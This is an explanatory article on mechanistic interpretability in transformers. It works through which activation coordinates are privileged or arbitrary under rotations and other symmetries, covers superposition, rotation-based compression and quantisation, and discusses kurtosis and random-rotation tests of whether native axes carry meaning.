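# Which coordinates inside a transformer can be interpreted, and why many cannot

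## Coordinates, directions and what makes a basis privileged

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It predicts the next word of a text. At each stage of the computation, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each position in the text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these vectors and the learned weights that produce them.

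An obvious way to start interpreting a transformer's vectors is to examine their entries one at a time. A small language model may use vectors with 1,280 entries. A researcher can pick one entry, run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that make the entry large. Sometimes the passages have a clear theme. Often they don't, and then it is hard to know whether the theme is obscure, the entry stands for several things at once, or single entries are the wrong thing to examine. For some parts of a transformer, the last explanation is the default expectation, for reasons of elementary geometry.

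### Vectors, axes and rotations

A vector with two entries, say (3, 2), is a point in a plane. The entries are its coordinates, which give how far it lies along each axis. A set of axes is called a basis. Rotating the axes changes the point's coordinates but not the point, and nothing about the point makes one basis preferable to another. A model's native axes are the ones in which the computer happens to store its activations, with one axis per entry.

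Suppose a network uses this plane to record two properties of a text, how French it is and how much it reads like a legal document. A feature is a property that the network represents. French at strength 3 gives the vector (3, 0), legal prose at strength 2 gives (0, 2), and a French contract with both gives (3, 2). Each coordinate can be interpreted on its own here because it records only one feature.

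Rotating every vector by 45 degrees moves the French text to (2.12, 2.12), the legal text to (−1.41, 1.41) and the French contract to (0.71, 3.54). The first coordinate rises with French and falls with legal prose, while the second rises with both, so neither has a simple interpretation. The rotation loses no information, and all lengths and angles stay the same. French now points along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and multiplying the entries of that direction pairwise with those of the French text or the French contract, then adding the results, recovers the original value of 3. The next layer of a network performs the same kind of multiplication, so if its weights rotate along with the vectors, its output does not change.

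*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Multiplying every embedding by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, produces a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. A researcher who had found a meaning in entry 417 of the original embeddings would have to explain why no entry in the new ones has that meaning.

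There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They considered restricting the word to properties that people understand, which rules out whatever a network may have discovered that people have not. They preferred a third option: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Four years later Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ask instead for a geometric structure among the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice most work assumes that the structure is a direction, so that an activation vector h is a weighted sum

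h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of a feature and each f its strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list a fair number of exceptions. The assumption is nonetheless what gives the question about coordinates a definite form: do the directions w lie along the native axes or not?

### The parts of a transformer

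Whether the axes can turn freely depends on what the model does with the vector, so the parts of the model matter.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding assigns each token a learned vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. "Reading" means multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, and "writing" means multiplying a result by another matrix and adding it back in. A standard layer does this twice:

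h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

The attention step moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are much shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the products. It scales these scores and applies a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights summing to 1. It then averages the values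 using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately. A first matrix expands the residual vector, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry by itself. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix brings the wide vector back to the width of the residual stream. An MLP neuron is one entry of the wide vector, after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix.

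Before each step reads from the residual stream, a normalisation scales the vector to a standard size. The common version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

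Most of these operations are additions and matrix multiplications. Matrix multiplications mix all the entries of a vector, and neither operation favours particular axes. LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, though most of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Only the softmax and the MLP nonlinearity really act entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, in the architecture they analysed, tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis, while the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not.

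### Three meanings of "privileged"

Most later work refers to the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the basis directions special. In the example of the French and legal texts, a ReLU on the original axes leaves the legal text (0, 2) unchanged. After the rotation, the same text is at (−1.41, 1.41). The ReLU changes this to (0, 1.41), and rotating back gives (1, 1), which has a positive French value even though the text contains no French. The rotation no longer cancels, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, and by that usage the residual stream has no neurons.

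"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that a privileged basis gives training an incentive to place features along the axes, but does not claim that features will end up there. It treats a privileged basis as only the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

Researchers have since used "privileged" for other findings, and three separate claims are easily confused. Axes are privileged by architecture when some operation in the model treats them differently from other directions, so that rotating them would change what the model computes. They are privileged by training when the architecture leaves them arbitrary but they differ measurably from random directions in the trained model. The third claim is about meaning, namely that an axis lines up with something a person can name.

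The residual stream shows why the first two need different names. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and residual vectors of 1,280 entries. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 entries at some point took values in the extreme tail of the distribution. If features pointed in random directions, each would instead spread thinly over all the entries, and the architecture gives no good reason for them to do otherwise. Barez and colleagues are right about the architecture when they write in late 2026 that the residual stream has a non-privileged basis, but the trained model in the 2023 paper did have a privileged one.

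In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish an axis that recurs in independently trained models from an axis that matches a property such as sentiment or grammatical number. A researcher can establish recurrence without knowing what the axis represents. Across 12 language models, they found that the native residual axes were slightly better than randomly rotated ones at both recurring and matching properties, but far worse than the best rotation they could find. They also point out that a privileged axis may still be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

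None of the three claims guarantees the next. The step from architecture to training, for example, can fail in a toy network that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 with a ReLU on its hidden layer. When they allowed the layer a bias (a constant added to each entry), training made all the biases positive. The entries then stayed above zero, so the ReLU left them unchanged and the layer behaved linearly. The architecture still privileged the axes, but there was no longer a reason for features to align with them.

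Unusual statistics also don't prove that a coordinate has a meaning, since an entry can be very large without representing anything in particular. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work showed that training favours certain coordinates, but not what kind of direction it favours.

Architecture alone also doesn't determine whether a neuron has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues gave another version of the toy network, without the bias, ten features to store in five hidden neurons. They kept the ReLU and changed only how often the features appeared. When each feature was present on at least about half of the inputs, every neuron served a single feature. When each was present on only 5 to 8 percent of inputs, the best solution packed eight features into the five neurons, and all five were polysemantic.

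### Rotated codes and overcrowded codes

That last result brings in a second reason why a coordinate can be unreadable, and it is a much more serious one than rotation.

The rotated plane of French and legal texts had two features and two dimensions, and the feature directions stayed at right angles after the rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree example to argue that the coordinate system alone can make neurons polysemantic, since rotating back gives each coordinate a single meaning again. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial way for a code to be distributed, because the underlying geometry has not changed. We should expect it wherever the architecture does not privilege particular axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that nothing there pushes a model to align its features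 with the axes, even if it has dimensions to spare. The features can still be separated by finding the right basis, though that may be hard in practice.

The same plane can also hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). This is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and a ReLU removes them, so the recovery is exact. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives the right features at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), which is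 also what the network stores when none of them is present, so no method of reading can tell those two inputs apart.

No change of basis fixes this. A rotation leaves the angles at 120 degrees. If the axes instead lie along w₁ and w₂, which aren't perpendicular, the coordinates are f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₃, because w₃ = −(w₁ + w₂), so both still include the third feature. A plane has only two coordinates, too few to give each of the three features its own. For n unit-length directions in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m. The three directions at 120 degrees have a total of 1.5, which is exactly this minimum, so no other arrangement of three directions in the plane has a smaller total.

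Training would produce such a code because features are often rare. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which two features, each either present or absent, are stored on a single line as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is, so the scheme fails only when both are present. If each feature independently appears on 5 percent of inputs, the total expected squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent. The scheme needs a nonlinear readout, because a purely linear one never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

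Trained toy networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have even more room, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with the dimension.

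If a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Such polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature, as the rotated plane shows and as work cited by Barez and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, but a 2021 calculation by Elhage and colleagues gives a reason to take it seriously in the residual stream. They calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write into it.

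A single coordinate looks much the same whether the code is rotated or overcrowded. In both cases it may respond to French, to contracts and perhaps to something else. Researchers can tell the two apart by the angles between feature directions, which they can inspect in a toy network but have to estimate in a trained one. Interpreting a rotated code requires a better set of axes, while interpreting an overcrowded one requires a list of more directions than there are dimensions and a nonlinear rule for deciding which of them are active. Sparse autoencoders are trained to learn such a list and rule.

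### An order of work

The first step in interpreting an activation vector can be to work out mathematically which changes of coordinates would leave the model's output unchanged. This shows which axes the architecture privileges. Training may have privileged others, so the next step is to compare the model's own axes with random directions. If some axes stand out, it is worth finding the cause before naming them, because a side effect of the training procedure can look very much like a feature.

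It makes sense to choose what to read only after this. In the residual stream, the architecture gives hardly any reason to prefer one basis over another. For MLP neurons, the native axes are a serious candidate. For attention heads, we also have to ask whether one head does one job. The last task is to check that the resulting parts belong to the model and not only to the description, by running the model with only those parts switched on and measuring how much of its behaviour survives.

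## Working out which changes of coordinates leave a transformer unchanged

The same test works at every place in a transformer. We multiply the activation vector there by an invertible matrix M, then by its inverse M⁻¹ before anything else uses it. The two cancel, so the output stays the same. We then try to merge M into the weights that come before and M⁻¹ into the weights that come after. If both merge, we have an ordinary transformer with new weights and new activations at that place, but the same output for every input. We then can't tell the old coordinates from the new ones by the model's behaviour.

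Merging fails when a nonlinear operation lies between the matrices and gives a different result on the transformed vector. Finding the changes of coordinates that leave a transformer unchanged therefore means checking which matrices can pass through each operation.

### The residual stream

Every weight matrix connected to a transformer's residual stream either writes to it or reads from it. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training algorithms, lists the embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps as writing, and the query, key and value matrices, the first MLP matrix and the unembedding as reading. If the transformer has no normalisation, we can choose any invertible matrix M and replace every writing matrix W with MW and every reading matrix W with WM⁻¹ without changing the output. The residual vector h becomes Mh at every layer, and the M⁻¹ in each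 reading matrix cancels the M.

M has to be the same throughout the model because each layer adds its result z to the vector h already in the stream. The sum of Mh and Mz is M(h + z), but two different matrices would leave a mixture that no later matrix could undo. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate rotation for each layer, so it has to add an extra matrix multiplication to the path that carries the old residual vector past each step. The constraint is useful for interpretation because a direction in layer 3 and the same direction in layer 30 stay matched under every permitted change of coordinates.

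Normalisation removes most of this freedom. Many current models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length, and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. The gains act on single entries, but they do not privilege the native axes, because they can be folded into the next weight matrix, W. Scaling the entries before multiplying by W has the same effect as scaling the columns of W. Once the gains are folded in, the normalisation only divides by length.

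For most invertible matrices M, applying M before that division and undoing it afterward changes the result. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If M doubles the first entry, the vector becomes (6, 4), its length is 7.21, and the division gives (0.83, 0.55). Undoing M leaves (0.42, 0.55), which is 0.69 times as long as it should be. For the vector (4, 3) the factor is 0.59, so no fixed change to the weights can correct the error. Rotations and reflections don't cause this error, because they preserve every length. Multiplying all vectors by a single number is also harmless, since the division removes it (up to a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero).

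The folding depends on a weight matrix coming directly after the gains. Some models also normalise what each step writes to the stream, with separate gains. The next operation there is an addition, so these gains have no following matrix to be folded into. If they are unequal, the architecture does privilege the native axes.

LayerNorm subtracts the average, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation is compatible with this step only if it leaves that direction fixed. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason LayerNorm isn't compatible with arbitrary rotations. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) works out that in a stream with d entries, rotations of the other d − 1 dimensions are still allowed.

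Ashkboos and colleagues got around the restriction by merging the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so that the average is always zero when the normalisation acts. LayerNorm then does the same as RMSNorm, up to a constant, so any rotation is allowed. The special direction still exists in the converted model, but no layer writes in that direction, and it rotates with the rest of the stream.

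This direction lies at the same angle to every native axis, so it gives no reason to examine entry 417 rather than entry 418. Elhage and colleagues also ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of the unusual coordinates in their 200-million-parameter model.

### What happens to angles

Interpretability research relies heavily on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a transformer without normalisation, it would mean very little in the residual stream. In the earlier example, French pointed along (1, 0) and legal prose along (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves French unchanged and moves legal prose to (1, 1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71, although the model behaves identically.

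RMSNorm rules out such an M. Only rotations, reflections and an overall rescaling remain, and these all preserve angles. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the lengths of hidden states and the angles between them, since these stay the same under every rotation. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026), François and Ravera propose rewriting the computation so that it uses only the products between token vectors and never refers to coordinates, but they have not yet built and tested such a model.

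A comparison between a residual vector and the direction that a later component reads should use that component's reading weights with the gains folded in. In a LayerNorm model, it also makes sense to subtract each vector's average first, because LayerNorm does this before the next layer receives the vector. For example, (11, 9, 10, 10) and (9, 11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but subtracting their average of 10 leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions.

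An angle that stays the same under every permitted change of coordinates is at least a fact about the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a small angle also indicates a similar meaning.

### Values

Inside an attention head, more changes of coordinates are allowed, because there is usually no normalisation between the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. The head uses the same attention weights for every coordinate of the values, so multiplying the values by M before averaging them is the same as multiplying their average by M, which M⁻¹ then cancels.

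A small example shows the cancellation. Write [a b; c d] for the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let

W_V = [1 0; 0 2], W_O = [3 0; 1 1], M = [1 1; 0 1], M⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 1].

Suppose the head attends equally to two positions, whose residual vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their values are (1, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (0.5, 1). W_O maps this average to (1.5, 1.5). The transformed weights are MW_V = [1 2; 0 2] and W_O M⁻¹ = [3 −3; 1 0]. With these weights, the values are (1, 0) and (2, 2), their average is (1.5, 1), and the output is again (1.5, 1.5).

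Each value coordinate responded to one of the two positions before the change, but now the first responds to both. The angle between the two values also fell from 90 degrees to 45, so even cosine similarities between values inside a head are arbitrary. But the product W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, is [3 0; 1 2] in both versions. This matrix determines what the head moves. Its inputs and outputs are in the residual stream, so a researcher can compare two values there by first multiplying each by W_O.

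### Queries and keys

Multiplying the keys by an invertible matrix M leaves the attention scores unchanged if the queries are multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. For example, we can double a key coordinate and halve the matching query coordinate. François and Ravera count only rotations because they apply the same matrix to both queries and keys. If the two matrices can differ, M can be any invertible matrix. All of these changes preserve the QK matrix, which is the product of the query and key weights.

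Even this product can include a term that doesn't affect the output. In a model without RoPE, adding the same bias to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels that shift. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) also finds that some attention biases cannot affect the output.

This freedom can mislead even researchers who never look at single coordinates. Some methods rank heads by their gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a head's weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every attention score unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled trained models this way, checked that their predictions had not changed,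 and ranked the heads again. Across 66 comparisons on language tasks, the old and new top three had a median of one head in common. In the largest of 14 tests that removed low-ranked heads, the two rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove, and the resulting models scored 50.92 and 94.84 percent on the same sentiment task.

Kim chose these rescalings to test the method, and ordinary models are closer to balance. In the eight public models studied, factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 were enough to equalise the paired weights. Still, even the mildest rescalings tested changed some rankings.

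#### What RoPE changes

Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) to encode token positions. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, their positions affect the result only through the difference between them. Each pair rotates at its own speed. With the usual settings and 64 coordinates, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest turns less than 8 degrees over a thousand tokens.

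These rotations stand between the query and key weights, so M must commute with the rotation at every distance to leave the scores unchanged. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate of the keys in one pair, and the matching change halves the first coordinate of the queries. For the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1), the score at distance zero is 0 in both the original and changed models. At a distance where RoPE turns the key to (1, 0), the original score is 1. The changed model gives 0.5, because its query is now (0.5, 0) but its key is the same as before, since doubling a first coordinate of zero has no effect.

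A change of coordinates can't mix different pairs, because they turn at different speeds. Within each pair, it can rotate the query and key by the same angle, then multiply both coordinates of one by a positive number and divide those of the other by it, as Bento (2026) describes in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of free choices from 4,096 to 64. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that no other changes to queries and keys leave the head's output the same, apart from special cases that training practically never produces. Values don't go through RoPE, so it doesn't restrict their changes of coordinates.

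RoPE therefore privileges the plane spanned by each pair of coordinates, but not the two axes within that plane. We can meaningfully ask how much a head uses its slow pairs, which hardly distinguish nearby positions from distant ones. Asking what the first coordinate of a slow pair represents isn't meaningful, because rotating the pair would replace that coordinate with a mixture of both.

#### Shared keys and query-key normalisation

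In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, which is called grouped-query attention. If 32 query heads share 8 sets, a change of coordinates for one set of values has to be undone in the output weights of all four heads that use it. We can therefore choose one matrix per shared set instead of one per head. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) sets this out for rotations. The coordinates are still arbitrary, but all heads in a group share them, so a researcher can compare value vectors within a group but not between groups.

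Some models also apply RMSNorm to each query and key before RoPE, often with a gain for every coordinate. Dividing by length rules out scaling the pairs separately. The gains matter more here than in the residual stream, because no weight matrix follows to fold them into. If the two gains in a pair differ, rotating the pair by 30 degrees would require gains that act along tilted axes, but the architecture only has gains along the native ones. A quarter turn still works, because it swaps the two axes, up to a sign, and the gains can be swapped to match. With such gains, the architecture therefore privileges the native query and key axes. If both the query gains and the key gains are equal within a pair, the pair can rotate freely again.

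### Why the heads stay separate

All these changes act inside one head, or one group of heads. The values of two different heads can be mixed freely only if the heads always attend identically, because each head computes its own softmax. This is true even though their outputs go into the same residual stream. Suppose one head attends to the previous token and another to the first token of the text. A mixed value coordinate would have to carry some information from each of those tokens, but every value coordinate in a head uses that head's attention weights.

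Heads can swap places because the layer adds their outputs, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Tran and colleagues show that reordering heads and changing coordinates inside them are the only changes that preserve an attention layer's function if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK matrix. Under these conditions, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads, and their heads match one to one. Their proof for RoPE depends on showing that the outputs of heads with different attention scores can't cancel one another for every input.

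So a researcher who reports what "head 7" does is describing a unit that the architecture fixes, whatever its number. The head may still do more than one thing.

### MLP neurons

Rotating a vector before the MLP's nonlinearity and rotating it back afterwards can change the output. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

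Reordering the neurons doesn't change a transformer's output as long as their input and output weights are reordered to match. If the neurons use ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged, because doubling a ReLU's input exactly doubles its output. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) describes both changes. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth nonlinearity that doesn't scale in this way, so of these two changes only reordering leaves its output unchanged.

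Many newer models have a gated MLP, usually of a type called SwiGLU. It computes two wide vectors, applies a smooth nonlinearity to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the two entry by entry. Bento and Seabra point out that both the nonlinearity and the multiplication rule out rotating these vectors. The vector without the nonlinearity can still be rescaled. As Kim describes, multiplying one of its entries by a number c and dividing the corresponding output weights by c leaves the model's output unchanged. This also works when c is negative, so even the sign of a neuron is a convention in these models. If a neuron's activation is positive on French text, that sign has no meaning by itself, and a large activation need not have a large effect. The direction and size of the effect also depend on the weights that carry the neuron's activation back to the residual stream.

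### Counting the freedom in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that researchers often use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. It doesn't use RoPE. Each head has 64 query and key coordinates and 64 value coordinates. A rotation in 64 dimensions has one independent angle for every pair of axes, which makes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. The query-key coordinates and the value coordinates can rotate separately, so the total is

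144 × 2 × 2,016 = 580,608.

Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) give this figure, about 0.5 percent of the model's parameters, in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. They also add biases during training that give each head a preferred direction.

The count leaves out stretches and shears, which GPT-2's heads also allow. An invertible 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 free numbers, and counting all of them across the heads gives 1,179,648. Van Nierop adds 293,761 for the rotations of the residual stream that LayerNorm allows, for a total of 1,473,409. Both counts are right for the changes they include. Bento and Seabra explain why rotations should be treated separately. Standard training includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, while a stretch usually doesn't, so weight decay favours some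 stretches over others but doesn't favour any particular rotation.

If a model of the same shape used RoPE, each head would have 32 query-key angles instead of 2,016, and the rotational total would fall to 294,912, almost all of it in the values. Splitting attention into more heads also reduces the redundancy. Morrow calculates that, without RoPE, the redundant share of the query and key weights is 1/(2H) for H heads, or about 4 percent for the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer and 50 percent for a single full-width head. Although these numbers are modest as a share of the parameters, the 2,016 angles leave the whole coordinate system undetermined for someone trying to read a value vector.

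### Compressing models by rotating them

The SliceGPT method uses this freedom to shrink models, which also tests the algebra at scale. It rotates the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions in which activations are largest on sample text, then deletes the axes with the least activity. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so only the deletion can make the model worse. Ashkboos and colleagues removed 25 percent of Llama-2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and kept 96 percent of its average score on a set of reasoning tasks, or 99 percent after brief retraining. They had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest weights without rotating. After only a few deletions, perplexity, a measure of prediction error that was 3.32 for the full 70B model, rose into the thousands.

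Later in 2024, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the largest entry of a vector determines their spacing, so one very large entry makes all the others imprecise. A rotation can spread that large value across several entries. For example, a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1 and −1 before scaling, turns (8, 1, 0, 1) into (5, 3, 4, 4), which has the same length but a largest entry of 5 instead of 8.

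The symmetries determine which of QuaRot's rotations can be stored in the weights. The method folds the RMSNorm gains into the weights, then merges one rotation into every matrix that touches the residual stream and others into the value and output weights of each head. While the model runs, it also has to rotate the queries and keys after RoPE, rotate the MLP neurons, and mix the outputs of different heads. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, Llama-2 70B kept 99 percent of its score on the reasoning tasks, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. The large residual entries disappeared before any rounding, with no change in the output, so the model evidently does not need those values to be concentrated in single coordinates.

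GaugeQuant, which Bento and Seabra published in 2026, learns the rotations during training. ("Gauge" is the physicists' term for a redundancy in a description.) It adds a penalty on the largest entries of the rotated values and MLP activations, which affects only the rotations. The method leaves queries and keys alone because RoPE allows too little freedom there to be useful. When Bento and Seabra stored the weights in 4 bits, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 5.45 with GaugeQuant and 11.16 without it. Qwen-2.5 0.5B had a perplexity of 16.76 with it and 25.62 without it. Without quantisation, the models had the same perplexity as versions that received the same extra training but no rotations.

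The practical benefit is less certain than the invariance. The perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. When activations were also 4-bit, accuracy on reasoning tasks improved for the Qwen model but not for Llama-2 7B. Rotating the MLP neurons while the model runs also makes an MLP step take 3 to 5 percent longer.

The model could be compressed because its coordinates could be changed without changing its output. Quantising the model removes that freedom, because rounding acts on each entry separately, as a ReLU does. What follows applies at ordinary precision.

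| Place | Changes that leave the output the same | Verdict on the native axes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, no normalisation | Any invertible matrix, shared by all layers | Arbitrary, and so are angles |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains folded in | Rotations, reflections and one overall scale, shared by all layers | Arbitrary, but angles are fixed |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with gains folded in | The same, provided the all-ones direction stays in place | Arbitrary; the one special direction is not an axis |
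| Values | Any invertible matrix for each head or shared set | Arbitrary, and so are angles; the OV matrix is fixed |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix for each head or shared set | Arbitrary, and so are angles |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | A rotation and a scaling within each pair | Pairs are privileged, the axes within them arbitrary |
| Queries and keys, RoPE and normalisation with unequal gains | Quarter turns within each pair | Privileged, up to exchange and sign |
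| Split into heads | Relabelling | Fixed |
| MLP neurons | Reordering; also positive rescaling with ReLU, and rescaling or a change of sign with SwiGLU | Privileged |

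## Testing whether a model's own axes say more than random directions

The architecture usually leaves the residual stream's native axes arbitrary, but training may still have aligned features with them. Researchers check this by measuring how unevenly an activation vector's magnitude is spread over its entries, or by replacing the native axes with random ones and seeing whether anything gets worse.

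### Kurtosis

Suppose the native axes are arbitrary, so that every feature points in a random direction. Sampling each entry of a vector independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and scaling the vector to length 1 gives a random direction, so the entries of a random direction look like a Gaussian sample. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and scaling or adding Gaussian numbers gives Gaussian numbers again. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2023 that the entries of an activation vector in arbitrary coordinates should therefore look Gaussian too.

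They checked this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For a vector x with d entries that average roughly zero, it is

kurtosis = d × (sum of all xᵢ⁴) / (sum of all xᵢ²)².

A Gaussian sample gives about 3. The value approaches d when a single entry carries nearly all of the vector's length.

In a vector with 1,000 entries and a squared length of 1, suppose one entry carries half the squared length and the other 999 carry the rest, with values distributed like a Gaussian sample. The large entry contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of fourth powers, while the others together contribute less than 0.001. Multiplying this sum by 1,000, the number of entries, gives a kurtosis of about 250. A random rotation makes the vector point in a random direction, so its kurtosis drops to about 3, usually between 2.7 and 3.3.

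Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each token's residual vector in their 200-million-parameter model and averaged it over many tokens. The average was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied one fixed random rotation to the same vectors, so the heavy tails depended on the native axes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tracked excess kurtosis through a training run and attributed the effect to Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights.

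A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove the axes are arbitrary. If each of 1,000 entries records exactly one feature, and the strengths of those features on a given text happen to look like a Gaussian sample, then every entry has a clear meaning but the kurtosis is still 3. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this exception, but they thought many features are sparse (absent from most inputs), which would rule it out.

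Kurtosis is also insensitive to mild preferences for the native axes. If the large entry in the example accounted for 10 percent of the squared length, the kurtosis would be about 12. At 1 percent, which is still ten times an average entry's share, it would be 3.04. A model could therefore favour its native axes in many small ways and still have about the same kurtosis as a model whose axes are arbitrary.

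Even a high value doesn't show that the large entries carry information. We have to compare the entries with something outside the vector to find that out.

### The rotation control in vision networks

In a rotation control, a researcher scores how well the model's individual axes match some target, such as a set of labelled concepts, then applies a random rotation to all the activations and computes the score again. The rotation preserves every length and angle, so a drop in the score must come from the change of axes.

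Vision researchers initially got a negative result. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random directions. One neuron's top images were handwritten digits with a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent, both in tests on handwritten digits and in tests on photographs with AlexNet, an early large image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the native axes were no better than random ones for inspecting a layer.

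But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the few at the top of each ranking. They acknowledged that looking at these images doesn't explain how a direction behaves on other inputs.

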